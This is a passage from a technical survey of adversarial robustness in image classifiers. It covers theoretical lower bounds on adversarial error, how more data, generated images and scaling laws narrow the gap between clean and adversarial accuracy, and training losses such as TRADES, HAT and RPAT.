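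Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, set out to test whether image datasets meet the assumptions of these theorems. For a clean error rate α, they consider every region that contains at least a share α of all images, and ask how small the share of images within ε of such a region can be. The answer is a lower limit on the adversarial error of any classifier with that clean error rate. (They count an answer as wrong if it doesn't match the true label of the altered image, which is the usual definition as long as small changes preserve the label.)

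For normally distributed data and an ℓ2 budget, the limit is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation in the direction in which the data vary most. Suppose α is 5% and ε is 0.5. If the pixel values varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25, roughly that of CIFAR-10 values, the adversarial error would have to be at least 64%. If the images instead varied by 5 in one direction, because many pixels brighten and darken together, the limit would be only 6.1%. The best place for the errors is then a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, at the far end of that direction.

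Gilmer and colleagues found such a half-space for MNIST. It contained 1% of the digits, and digits were on average 6.59 away from it. For an ordinary network with a clean error of 0.7%, the average distance from a digit to the nearest error was only 1.3. So on real digits, unlike on the spheres, the network's errors were much closer to the data than geometry requires.

Nobody knows the true distribution of photographs, so Mahloujifar and colleagues searched for the best region using samples. They used simple shapes built from boxes or balls, because the share of a sample inside such a shape reliably estimates the true share. They concluded that concentration does not explain most of the vulnerability of robust models.

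Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, repeated the search with half-spaces and found better regions, which lowered the estimated minimum adversarial error on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from about 18% to 6.3%. The 6.3% includes clean errors, so the gap that concentration forces at their assumed clean error rate is even smaller.

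These estimates ignore labels, which *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) considers essential to finding the true limit. For example, the best region might consist of all the brightest images, but an otherwise accurate classifier is unlikely to misclassify exactly those, so the true limit could be higher.

### The lowest possible error on a dataset

Another way to find a limit is to use the labels and count conflicts, meaning pairs of images from different classes, such as a cat and a horse, that are within 2ε of each other. Under attack, any classifier gets at least one image in each pair wrong. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned this into an exact calculation for two classes:

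1. Take the same number of images from each class and measure the distance between every cat and every horse.
2. Mark each pair that is no more than 2ε apart.
3. Match as many cats as possible with horses from marked pairs, using each image only once.
4. Divide the number of matches by the total number of images.

With two classes of 2,000 images each and 200 matches, the lowest possible adversarial error is 200/4,000 = 5%. The theorem, which comes from optimal transport (the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another most efficiently), proves that some classifier achieves this error.

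They applied the method to 2,000 training images from each of two classes. Adversarially trained networks had higher error than the minimum possible, and the gap grew with the ℓ2 budget. On CIFAR-10, training stopped working altogether at a budget of about 1.5. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the classes were too far apart for the minimum to be informative.

In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) extended the calculation to more than two classes, where several images can conflict at once. Suppose an attacker can move any two of three equally common images, each from a different class, to a shared point, but can't move all three to the same point. A classifier that guesses at random between the two possible classes at each shared point is right half the time. If the attacker can move all three images to one point, the best possible accuracy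 falls to a third. Dai and colleagues find the best classifier by linear programming, with one constraint for each set of conflicting images.

The table compares these minimums on CIFAR-10 with the errors of robust models. The minimums at the two usual budgets follow from the distances between the closest training images of different classes, and the other two come from Dai and colleagues. The model errors are for the RobustBench leader trained by Bartoldson and colleagues, the robust network that Paiton and colleagues measured, and the best certified models in 2023. Certified errors can overstate the true adversarial error.

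| Budget | Lowest possible error on the sample | Error of a robust model |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 0% | 26.3% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 0% | 34.6% |
| ℓ2, 1 | about 0% | 60% (certified) |
| ℓ2, 2 | about 0% | 80% (certified) |

At larger budgets, networks can't fit even their training images. Dai and colleagues trained networks with TRADES on 1,000 images each of planes, birds and ships. The error on these images stayed near 60% at a budget where the lowest possible error was almost zero. Random guessing would give 67%. Larger networks helped only at the smallest budget tested, an ℓ2 budget of 1.

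The minimum error can be zero on a sample of photographs but higher across all photographs. The best classifier for the whole distribution has, on average, the same error on a sample as on the distribution, and the best classifier for the sample does at least as well on that sample. Sample minimums are therefore too low on average, and they rise as images are added. For three classes of MNIST digits at an ℓ2 budget of 3, Dai and colleagues found a minimum of 8.8% with 1,000 images per class and 11.0% with the full training set.

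For photographs, the minimum might rise extremely slowly as images are added. If images vary along k dimensions, halving the distance to the nearest neighbour takes roughly 2ᵏ times as many images. For CIFAR-10, with an estimated 35 dimensions, that is about 34 billion times as many. A dataset of 60,000 images could therefore have no conflicts even if the underlying classes overlapped.

This problem affects the concentration estimates less, because simple regions behave much the same on a sample as on the whole distribution. For perturbations of 8/255, these estimates put the limit at about 6%, while the best model in the table has an adversarial error of 26.3% and a gap of 20 points. High dimension probably accounts for only a few of those points. Most of the gap must come from overlap between classes that neither method can detect, or from what networks fail to learn.

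## How far more data and larger models close the gap

Yang and colleagues found that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was robust on its training images but much less robust on new ones. The usual remedy is more training data and a larger network to make use of it. These account for much of the rise in adversarial accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, from about 45% in 2017 to about 75% in 2026.

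### Why robustness can take more examples than accuracy

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had already seen the same failure in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. Their CIFAR-10 network classified the whole training set correctly even under attack, but its adversarial accuracy on test images was only 47%. As they added training images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, clean accuracy levelled off well before adversarial accuracy did.

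They then proved that some tasks need far more examples for robustness than for accuracy. In their main model, the label y is +1 or −1, and the input follows a normal distribution with mean yθ and variance σ² in each of d dimensions. The vector θ has length √d, so a typical coordinate of the mean has size 1. The standard deviation σ may be as large as a constant times d^(1/4), which in high dimensions is much larger than a typical coordinate of the mean.

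One labelled example is enough for accuracy. If a learner multiplies the example by its label and uses the result as the weights w of a linear classifier, the clean error is very likely to be 1% or less. For an equally low adversarial error at a constant ℓ∞ budget ε of up to 1/4, the learner can average n such examples, where n is of order

ε²√d

No learning algorithm can succeed with far fewer training examples. If their number n is below a constant times ε²√d / log d, the expected adversarial error of any algorithm is almost 1/2, about the same as always giving the same answer.

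For example, when d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25, training on a single example gives weights that each contain a signal of about 1 and noise of about 5. On a clean input, the noise mostly cancels across the 10,000 coordinates. The score averages 10,000 on the correct side of zero with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is almost always right. An attacker prevents the cancelling by moving every coordinate by ε against its weight, which lowers the score by about 10,200 and reduces accuracy to about 47%. Averaging four examples halves the noise in the weights, so the attacker can lower the score by only about 5,400, and adversarial accuracy rises above 99.9%.

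The gap in this model comes only from a lack of data, whereas in the task of Tsipras and colleagues no amount of data removes it. Photographs do not follow spherical normal distributions, so we can't use the theorem to calculate how many of them a network needs. Even a small change to the distribution can change how much data robustness requires. In a second model, where every coordinate is +1 or −1, linear classifiers again need many more examples for robustness, but a classifier that first rounds each coordinate does not. Schmidt and colleagues think this explains why robustness is easier to achieve on MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white.

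### More data and the loss of clean accuracy

Adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy less when there are more training images. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020), Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues compared standard and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. They found that the difference in clean accuracy shrank as the subsets grew, and suggest that it would disappear with unlimited data.

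Their explanation is that correctly labelled perturbations can mislead a learner that has few examples. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, and the learner always picks the smallest weights that fit the data. From the single example (0, 0, 1) with y = 1, the learner infers y = x₃. Adding the perturbed example (1, 1, 1) with its correct value, 2, changes the inferred rule to y = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + x₃. The weight on x₁ is now closer to the truth, but the weight on x₂ should be 0. If x₁ has variance 1 and x₂ has variance 10, the mean squared error on new data rises from 1 to 2.75. One more independent example would determine the rule exactly.

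Unlabelled images can help in the same way, through a method called robust self-training:

1. Train a standard model on the labelled images.
2. Use it to label a large set of unlabelled images.
3. Train a robust model on both sets.

Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, the final model's clean error is no higher than the standard model's and its adversarial error equals its clean error, leaving no gap. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 under a 20-step attack, with gaps calculated from the accuracies. Self-training used 500,000 unlabelled images.

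| Training | Clean | Adversarial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.2% | 0.8% | 94.4 |
| Standard, with self-training | 96.4% | 0.3% | 96.1 |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% | 41.5 |
| Adversarial, with self-training | 91.8% | 58.5% | 33.3 |
| TRADES | 84.0% | 55.4% | 28.6 |
| TRADES, with self-training | 89.7% | 63.1% | 26.6 |

Extra images did not make the standard model more robust. With adversarial training, they narrowed the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy by 8 points. They also reduced the loss of clean accuracy, relative to a standard model trained on the same images, from 7.9 points to 4.6. With TRADES, both accuracies rose by 6 to 8 points, so the gap hardly changed.

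With very few training examples, adversarial training can lower adversarial accuracy. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and tested the networks against an attack that covers two-by-two blocks of pixels with a black mask. Adversarial training gave lower accuracy under this attack than standard training did on small subsets, but higher accuracy on large ones.

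They prove a similar result for a linear classifier with fewer examples than dimensions. One coordinate is r/2 or −r/2 depending on the class, and all the others are noise. Training against attacks on the informative coordinate has the same effect as moving every example closer to the true boundary. This shrinks the difference between the classes in that coordinate but leaves the noise unchanged, so the boundary with the widest margin relies more on the noise. With 50 examples in 1,000 dimensions, r = 12, noise of variance 1 and an attack budget of 4.5, the adversarial error is about 2% after standard training and about 30% after adversarial training. The result applies to attacks that directly hide or weaken what identifies the object, but not to ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, where standard networks have almost no adversarial accuracy for adversarial training to reduce.

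### How fast the need for data can grow

The number of examples needed for robustness can also grow exponentially with the dimension. Prach and Lampert construct tasks in which all coordinates but the last are +1 or −1 at random, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. The last coordinate is a tiny number with the same sign as the label. A standard classifier can classify every clean example correctly from this number, but an attacker can set it to zero. A robust classifier has to learn the function from the other coordinates, and it can do no better than chance on combinations of signs that never occurred in training.

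With 50,000 training examples, 23 dimensions are enough to keep any learning algorithm's average adversarial accuracy over all such tasks at or below 50.6%. This is because the training set covers at most 1.2% of the 2²² (about 4.2 million) possible combinations. Nakkiran's example had a similar structure, but there the obstacle was computing time.

Prach and Lampert also prove that if some classifier is robust to ℓ∞ changes of size δ, then 37 · ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ examples are always enough for a nearest-neighbour rule to reach 99% adversarial accuracy against changes of size δ/2. This number grows exponentially with d, the input dimension. For CIFAR-10, the distances that Yang and colleagues measured suggest a δ of about 0.106, which gives 37 followed by 3,072 zeros. Photographs surely require far fewer examples than this worst case.

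Prach and Lampert trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 on subsets of CIFAR-10, keeping the total computation the same. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255. Adding computation without adding data helped much less. The networks could reach almost perfect certified accuracy on their training images, so their size was not the limiting factor.

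CIFAR-10 also contains faint but useful patterns, similar to the tiny coordinate in the theorem. Prach and Lampert ranked the 3,072 directions in the space of images by how much the photographs vary along them. Removing the top 512 directions left only about 2% of the variance, but a standard network trained on what remained still reached about 85% clean accuracy. They made another dataset by keeping the top 16 directions and everything below the top 512. On this dataset, standard training reached 86% clean accuracy, but robust training reached only 35% certified accuracy. Standard networks can therefore learn from faint patterns that a robust network has to ignore, so the robust network has a harder task with the same number of images.

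### Training on generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers now make more with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) replaced images from an older diffusion model with ones from a newer model and kept nearly the same training method. The table compares results for one network design, WideResNet-70-16, under AutoAttack at 8/255. The last two columns are calculated from the accuracies.

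| Dataset | Generated images | Clean | Adversarial | Gap | Share of correct images within ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% | 28.2 | 33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 million, older generator | 88.74% | 66.11% | 22.6 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 million, newer generator | 91.98% | 65.54% | 26.4 | 29% |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 million, newer generator | 93.25% | 70.69% | 22.6 | 24% |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 60.86% | 30.03% | 30.8 | 51% |
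| CIFAR-100 | 50 million, newer generator | 75.22% | 42.67% | 32.6 | 43% |

On CIFAR-10, the newer generator raised clean and adversarial accuracy by about 4.5 points each over the previous best, so the gap did not change. On CIFAR-100, both accuracies rose by more than 12 points and the gap widened. The share of correctly classified images that lie within ε of the decision boundary fell on both datasets, an improvement that the gap does not show.

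The networks with more images also trained for longer, so not all of the improvement comes from the number of images. A smaller network reached about the same adversarial accuracy with 20 million images and 2,400 epochs (67.31%) as with 50 million images and 1,600 epochs (67.17%).

The newer generator had learned from the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, so its output contained no new information about the classes. The original photographs must have held more information about robust classification than earlier training had extracted. This qualifies the sample complexity argument. A theorem like that of Schmidt and colleagues limits what any method can learn from a dataset, even one that trains a generator on it first, and networks trained without generated images were still well short of any such limit.

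### Scaling laws and the predicted plateau

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this approach could go. They trained eight WideResNets, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven generator settings of different quality. With rare exceptions a network saw each image only once, so further training always meant new data. They fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images to runs with four of these generator settings, and it also predicted the loss accurately for two others:

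L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. Bartoldson and colleagues let B and E depend on image quality, measured by a standard score called FID. An FID of 0 would mean that generated images match real ones statistically. For that ideal case, they found A = 6.69, α = 0.24, B = 9.89, β = 0.23 and E = 0.48.

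Because the exponents are small, halving the first term takes 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes 20 times as many images. Halving both takes about 370 times as much computation.

Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to choose better combinations of network and dataset. They found that Wang and colleagues' largest network, the previous record holder, had too many parameters for its training data. With the same computation, a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million reached 71.59% adversarial accuracy, about a point more than the record holder. Another network trained only on generated images reached 71.7%. Their best network, with 366 million parameters and 500 million training images (300 million of them distinct), is the one with 93.68% clean and 73.71% adversarial accuracy.

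To turn the loss into an accuracy, they fitted a straight line to their results:

adversarial accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

With an unlimited network and unlimited perfect images, the fitted loss L is 0.48 and the accuracy is 89.8%, which is the predicted plateau near 90%. No existing generator can produce such images. For one of the best available generators, the fitted loss levels off at 0.56, which gives a plateau of about 84%.

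The formula also gives a rough breakdown of the best network's errors. It predicts an adversarial accuracy of 73.5% for a network with that size and training data, close to the measured figure. Of the 26.5 points of predicted error, about 10 come from the limited size of the network and dataset and 6 from imperfect images. The other 10 would remain at any scale.

Those last 10 points are the least certain part of the result. They depend on extrapolating the curve from accuracies in the seventies to 90%. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted an alternative formula in which E is 0.52, which lowers the plateau to about 87%. The fit covers only one family of networks and one training method, so E could include errors that a different design would avoid.

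The compute estimate is less sensitive to such details. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited perfect images, matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024. That is roughly 700 million times as many operations as their best network took (about 1.4 × 10²¹).

### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

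A plateau below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer showed their original class. To check, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and OpenAI's GPT-4 each assigned a class to every attacked image and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then classified the unaltered versions. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered ones.

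An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, most raters gave the same wrong answer as the network, so the attack had apparently produced a recognisable object of another class. The other invalid images showed nothing clear.

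On average, the people were right about 64% of the 2,629 images. If they were also right about all 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, they would score 90.46% on the full test set. Under the same assumption, GPT-4 would score 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues see the match between the human score of 90.46% and the predicted plateau as evidence that invalid images cause the plateau. The match may be partly luck, because the predicted plateau varies by 3 points with the choice of formula, and the human score comes from three raters who worked on the project. The human score also differs from a usual adversarial accuracy because the images were altered to fool the network. Images altered to fool people would probably fool them more often. If only the 727 invalid images were impossible to classify, the limit would be 92.7%.

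Invalid images explain only a minority of the network's gap. Its clean accuracy is 93.68%, so 632 of the 2,629 images were already wrong before any attack and don't count towards the gap. The other 1,997 make up the 20.0 points. Even if all 727 invalid images were among those 1,997, they would account for only 7.3 points, and the other 12.7 would come from images whose class the raters could still recognise. If the invalid images instead included all 632 that were wrong from the start, the remaining 95 would explain only 1 point.

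Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's adversarial accuracy to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%, a gap of 17 points. But the share of invalid images may grow as networks improve. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks on robust networks fooled people more easily than attacks on standard ones did. They also found that the weaker attacks used in training can produce invalid images. One such attack changed a test image of a horse into something that looked like a mix of a horse and a dog.

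### Where the record stands

By July 2026, the network of Bartoldson and colleagues no longer had the highest adversarial accuracy. In Bunzel's list of the most robust models on RobustBench at that date, the leader on each benchmark below is a network modified by MeanSparse, a 2024 method applied to trained networks. The gaps are calculated from his figures.

| Benchmark | Leading network | Clean | Adversarial | Gap |
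|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 18.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | WideResNet-70-16 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 30.4 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | Swin-L | 78.80% | 62.12% | 16.7 |

Under ℓ∞ attacks, the gap between clean and adversarial accuracy is smaller on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, partly because the ImageNet attacks have half the perturbation budget and partly because clean accuracy is lower. On both datasets, attacks succeed on about a fifth of the images that the leading network classifies correctly. The leading ImageNet network is also 12.2 points less accurate on clean images than the best standard model.

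The table omits a strong result from 2025 because the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a large vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with the 50 million generated images from Wang and colleagues. The model reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% adversarial accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Its gap of 20.8 points is wider than the leader's because its clean accuracy is 2 points higher and its adversarial accuracy is 0.3 points lower.

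This network's adversarial accuracy depended on both its size and its long training. A smaller transformer had 71.31% adversarial accuracy after 2,000 epochs and 72.52% after 6,000, while the large one had 72.17% after 2,000 and reached 74.97% only after 10,000. Generated images had a larger effect than either. In a shorter experiment with the smaller transformer and a weaker attack, training on real images alone gave 77.16% clean and 56.85% adversarial accuracy. When nine tenths of the images were generated, both rose by about 17 points, to 94.40% and 73.77%, and the gap stayed between 20 and 21 points.

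Small networks that train quickly are still far behind. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with its fast method reaches at best 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255. That is only about 6 points higher than the much older network of Mądry and colleagues.

These records don't test the predicted plateau, because 75% is well below even the 84% limit that the formula gives for existing generators. The transformer beat the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues with a sixth as many distinct generated images, which shows that progress towards the plateau depends on more than scale. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares 36 vision models, but under attacks such as random perturbations and geometric masks. Those attacks don't search for the nearest point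 on the decision boundary, so they can't show where worst-case accuracy will level off.

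## How the training objective and model design change the gap

Two networks of the same size trained on the same images can have different gaps, because the gap also depends on the loss function and the network's design. Most of the changes described here raise accuracy by one to three points, far less than the 17 points that Wu and colleagues gained from generated images. But they help show why training for robustness lowers clean accuracy, and whether that loss is avoidable.

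### The two terms of the TRADES loss

Zhang and colleagues built TRADES on their split of the adversarial error into clean error and boundary error. Let p(x) be the list of probabilities that the network gives to the classes for image x. TRADES minimises the average over the training images of

−log p_y(x) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

The first term is the cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image. In the second term, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ), which is zero when two lists of probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. The attack searches for the permitted change that moves the network's prediction furthest from its prediction on the clean image, and β sets how heavily the loss penalises that movement. The second term does not use the label y, so it can also be computed on unlabelled images. Ordinary adversarial training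 has only one term, −log p_y(x + δ), so it cannot weight the two errors separately.

At δ = 0 the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so a gradient attack starting from the clean image would never change it. Zhang and colleagues therefore add a little random noise before the first step.

In the two-class version, the second term is an upper limit on the gap. The network has one score f(x), whose sign gives the class, and the second term is the largest value of φ(f(x)f(x + δ)/λ) over the permitted changes δ. The function φ is a loss that is at least 1 when its input is zero or negative, and λ corresponds to 1/β. If the boundary lies within ε of x, some permitted change flips the sign of the score or brings it to zero, so the product f(x)f(x + δ) is zero or negative and the term is at least 1. The term's average over all images is therefore at least the share of images near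 the boundary, which includes every image in the gap. The version with KL divergence extends this idea to many classes without the same guarantee.

A larger β favours networks whose predictions are steadier but less confident. Suppose network A gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 under attack, while network B gives it 0.7 in both cases. The first term of the loss is 0.11 for A and 0.36 for B, and the second is 0.23 for A and 0 for B. With β = 1, A has the lower loss (0.33 against 0.36). With β = 6, A's loss rises to 1.46 and B's stays at 0.36.

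Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD, limiting perturbations to 0.031, or about 8/255. Subtracting their adversarial accuracy from their clean accuracy gives the gap for each β.

| β | Clean | Adversarial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% | 64.8 |
| 0.2 | 89.56% | 37.71% | 51.9 |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% | 42.3 |
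| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% | 37.0 |
| 4 | 82.90% | 50.25% | 32.7 |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% | 31.1 |

As β rose from 0.1 to 0.2, the network gained 6.4 points of adversarial accuracy for each point of clean accuracy it lost, but only a third of a point as β rose from 4 to 5. The gap still shrank by 1.6 points in the last step, but 1.2 of those points came from the fall in clean accuracy. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points and raised adversarial accuracy by 4.6.

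### Moving along the curve and shifting it

Changing β moves a model along a trade-off curve between clean and adversarial accuracy. A better method shifts the curve, so a model can have higher adversarial accuracy at the same clean accuracy.

Comparing two models often can't show whether a training method improves the trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy or only moves along the same curve. Zhang and colleagues compared TRADES with the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which had 87.30% clean and 47.04% adversarial accuracy under the 20-step attack. On the same network design, TRADES with β = 6 reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% adversarial accuracy. Because adversarial accuracy was much higher but clean accuracy was lower, this could be a movement along a single curve. With β = 1, TRADES reached 88.64% and 49.14%, both higher than the older network's figures,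 so its curve passes above that network's result.

### Margins larger than the budget requires

To be robust at a budget of 8/255, a network only needs its decision boundary to be just over 8/255 from each image. In *Reducing Excessive Margin to Achieve a Better Accuracy vs. Robustness Trade-Off*, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2022) found that adversarial training moves the boundary further out than necessary in certain adversarial directions. They argue that this lowers clean accuracy. A boundary that moves too far from images of one class can misclassify some images of another.

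This fits the earlier finding by Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues that adversarial training enlarged a network's margins most at high frequencies, even though the training perturbations were mostly low-frequency.

The remedy, helper-based adversarial training (HAT), adds a third term to the TRADES loss. If r is the adversarial perturbation of an image x, HAT creates a "helper" image further out in the same direction, such as x + 2r. It labels the helper with the class that a standard network predicts for x + r, which is usually wrong for x. HAT trains the network to predict the original label at x + r and the helper's label at x + 2r, so the decision boundary should settle between them.

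On CIFAR-10, Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli report 84.90% clean and 49.08% adversarial accuracy for a ResNet-18 trained with HAT. Pang and colleagues trained the same design with TRADES (β = 6) and got 81.47% and 49.14%. HAT's clean accuracy was therefore 3.4 points higher, with almost the same adversarial accuracy, although differences between the two training set-ups may explain part of this. On CIFAR-100, *Robust Alignment* lists HAT at 59.19% and 23.75%, against 55.39% and 24.51% for TRADES, so the higher clean accuracy came with a small loss of robustness.

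### A loss that penalises justified changes in the output

In the earlier example, networks A and B both chose the right class with and without an attack, but TRADES penalised A because the attack lowered its confidence. Pang and colleagues argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that such penalties cause much of the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

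Let p*(x) be the true class probabilities for an image. Adversarial training, in its idealised form, minimises the average of

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p*(x) ‖ p(x + δ))

The network's output at every nearby point should therefore match the true probabilities at x, but the true probabilities change from point to point. Suppose a photograph shows a cat with probability 0.95, and a slightly altered version shows a cat with probability 0.75. The network minimises the loss by outputting 0.95 for both instead of the true probabilities, so training makes its outputs too smooth.

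Pang and colleagues replace p*(x) with p*(x + δ) and call the result the self-consistent robust error, or SCORE. It is zero for a network that outputs the true probabilities, so a network can minimize it without giving up clean accuracy.

Nobody knows the true probabilities near a photograph, so SCORE can't be minimised directly. Pang and colleagues instead bound it. Suppose we measure differences between probabilities with a true distance, which KL divergence is not. Let R be the usual adversarial training error, S the self-consistent error, and C the average of the largest change in the true probabilities within the budget. The triangle inequality gives

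|R − C| ≤ S ≤ R + C

While R is large, reducing it lowers the upper limit on S. Once R falls below C, further training raises the lower limit on S. For example, if C is 0.12 and training reduces R to 0.02, S must be at least 0.10. In a one-dimensional task with C of about 0.12, S began to rise when R fell to about 0.12. Pang and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why adversarial training overfits if it runs for too long.

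Plain distances worked badly as training losses, so the paper used the squared difference between the two lists of probabilities and clipped the loss at a threshold. In ordinary adversarial training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, this raised clean accuracy from 82.46% to 82.80% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 48.39% to 49.63%, averaged over five runs.

They also trained a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, with a million generated images. An earlier method had reached 85.97% clean and 60.73% adversarial accuracy with this design. TRADES with squared error and β = 4 reached 88.10% and 61.51%. With β = 6, squared error reached only 86.64% and 60.78%, so most of the improvement over the earlier method seems to have come from the smaller β.

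Pang and colleagues' argument concerns a fault in the training loss, not in how researchers measure the gap. Adversarial accuracy only requires the predicted class to stay the same, and they assume that the true class never changes within the perturbation budget. They accept that some conflict remains in practice, because a network trained on a limited number of images can't learn the true probabilities.

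### Images that still fool a robust network

In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry*, Wang and Liu (2025) tested the common assumption that the images on which a robust network still fails are those it has learned least well. Researchers who make this assumption try to reduce the failures by giving these images more weight or otherwise training the network harder on them.

In one study, researchers recorded the scores that ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 gave each test image before and after a perturbation. The mean squared difference between the two sets of scores measures how much the perturbation changed the network's response. The researchers then compared images the network got right after the perturbation with images it got wrong.

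When a standard network was tested with random perturbations, its scores changed more on the images it got wrong than on those it got right. Training on random perturbations made the difference smaller but did not reverse it. In an adversarially trained network under a 20-step PGD attack, the scores changed less on the images it got wrong. Adversarial training aims to keep the output steady, so by that measure the network had learned these images better than the ones it classified correctly under attack. Wang and Liu conclude that the boundary is too close to these images, and that making their scores even steadier keeps the network from using information that could move the boundary away.

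This surprising measurement has a simpler explanation. An image with a small logit margin needs only a small change in its scores to change class, so failures should be common among images whose scores move little. Ngnawé and colleagues had already found that images with small logit margins in robust networks tend to lie close to the boundary. Wang and Liu also sorted images only by the answer after the attack, so their failures include images that were misclassified before it. These make up about a third of the failures in a network with 82.92% clean accuracy and 50.61% accuracy under this attack. The experiment shows that unsteady scores don't distinguish the failures, but not that too much steadiness causes them.

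The proposed remedy is to let the scores change gradually on the way to the adversarial example. Let z(x) be the list of scores, x′ the adversarial example and m the point halfway between x and x′. The method, called RPAT, adds a penalty on the difference between

z(m) − z(x) and z(x′) − z(m)

If the score for "cat" is 6 on the clean image and 2 on the adversarial one, the penalty is zero when the score at the midpoint between them is 4. A midpoint score of 5.5 is penalised because nearly all the change happens in the second half of the path. The penalty reduces the curvature of the scores in the direction of the attack, much as CURE reduced the curvature of the loss. It is also zero if the scores don't change at all, so the scores can change gradually but don't have to.

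Wang and Liu added RPAT to four training methods on three datasets and tested the networks with AutoAttack at 8/255. Clean and adversarial accuracy both rose in nine of the twelve cases. On CIFAR-10, adding RPAT to ordinary adversarial training raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.20% and adversarial accuracy from 46.74% to 48.00%. The worst result was with a method called MART, where clean accuracy fell from 77.93% to 75.44% and adversarial accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

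### Weaker perturbations for images near the boundary

Earlier methods differed in how they trained on images close to the boundary. GAIRAT gives them more weight, while MMA perturbs them less. In Wang and Liu's comparison on CIFAR-10, both reached only about 37% adversarial accuracy, compared with about 50% for most other methods.

Wang, Liu and three colleagues examined the question directly in *Robust Alignment*. They defined a boundary image as a training image that the network classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget, 0.8/255, can change to another class. They then trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in several ways:

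- With the full 8/255 perturbation on all correctly classified images, as the baseline. Misclassified images were left unperturbed.
- With the perturbation of boundary images reduced to 0.8/255 or to zero.
- With the perturbation of the other correctly classified images reduced to 0.8/255 or to zero.

Reducing the perturbation of boundary images hardly changed the network's final adversarial accuracy, and the 0.8/255 setting raised its clean accuracy. Reducing the perturbation of the other images made the network much less robust.

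The two groups probably differ greatly in size, which makes the contrast less striking. In the robust network that Paiton and colleagues measured, only 5% of correctly classified test images lay within an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 of the boundary. If boundary images are similarly rare in training, changing how the network learns them should have little effect on adversarial accuracy, so the gain in clean accuracy from such a small group is the more interesting result. In a later test in the same study, weaker perturbations for these images improved both clean and adversarial accuracy, so "no effect on robustness" is only approximately right.

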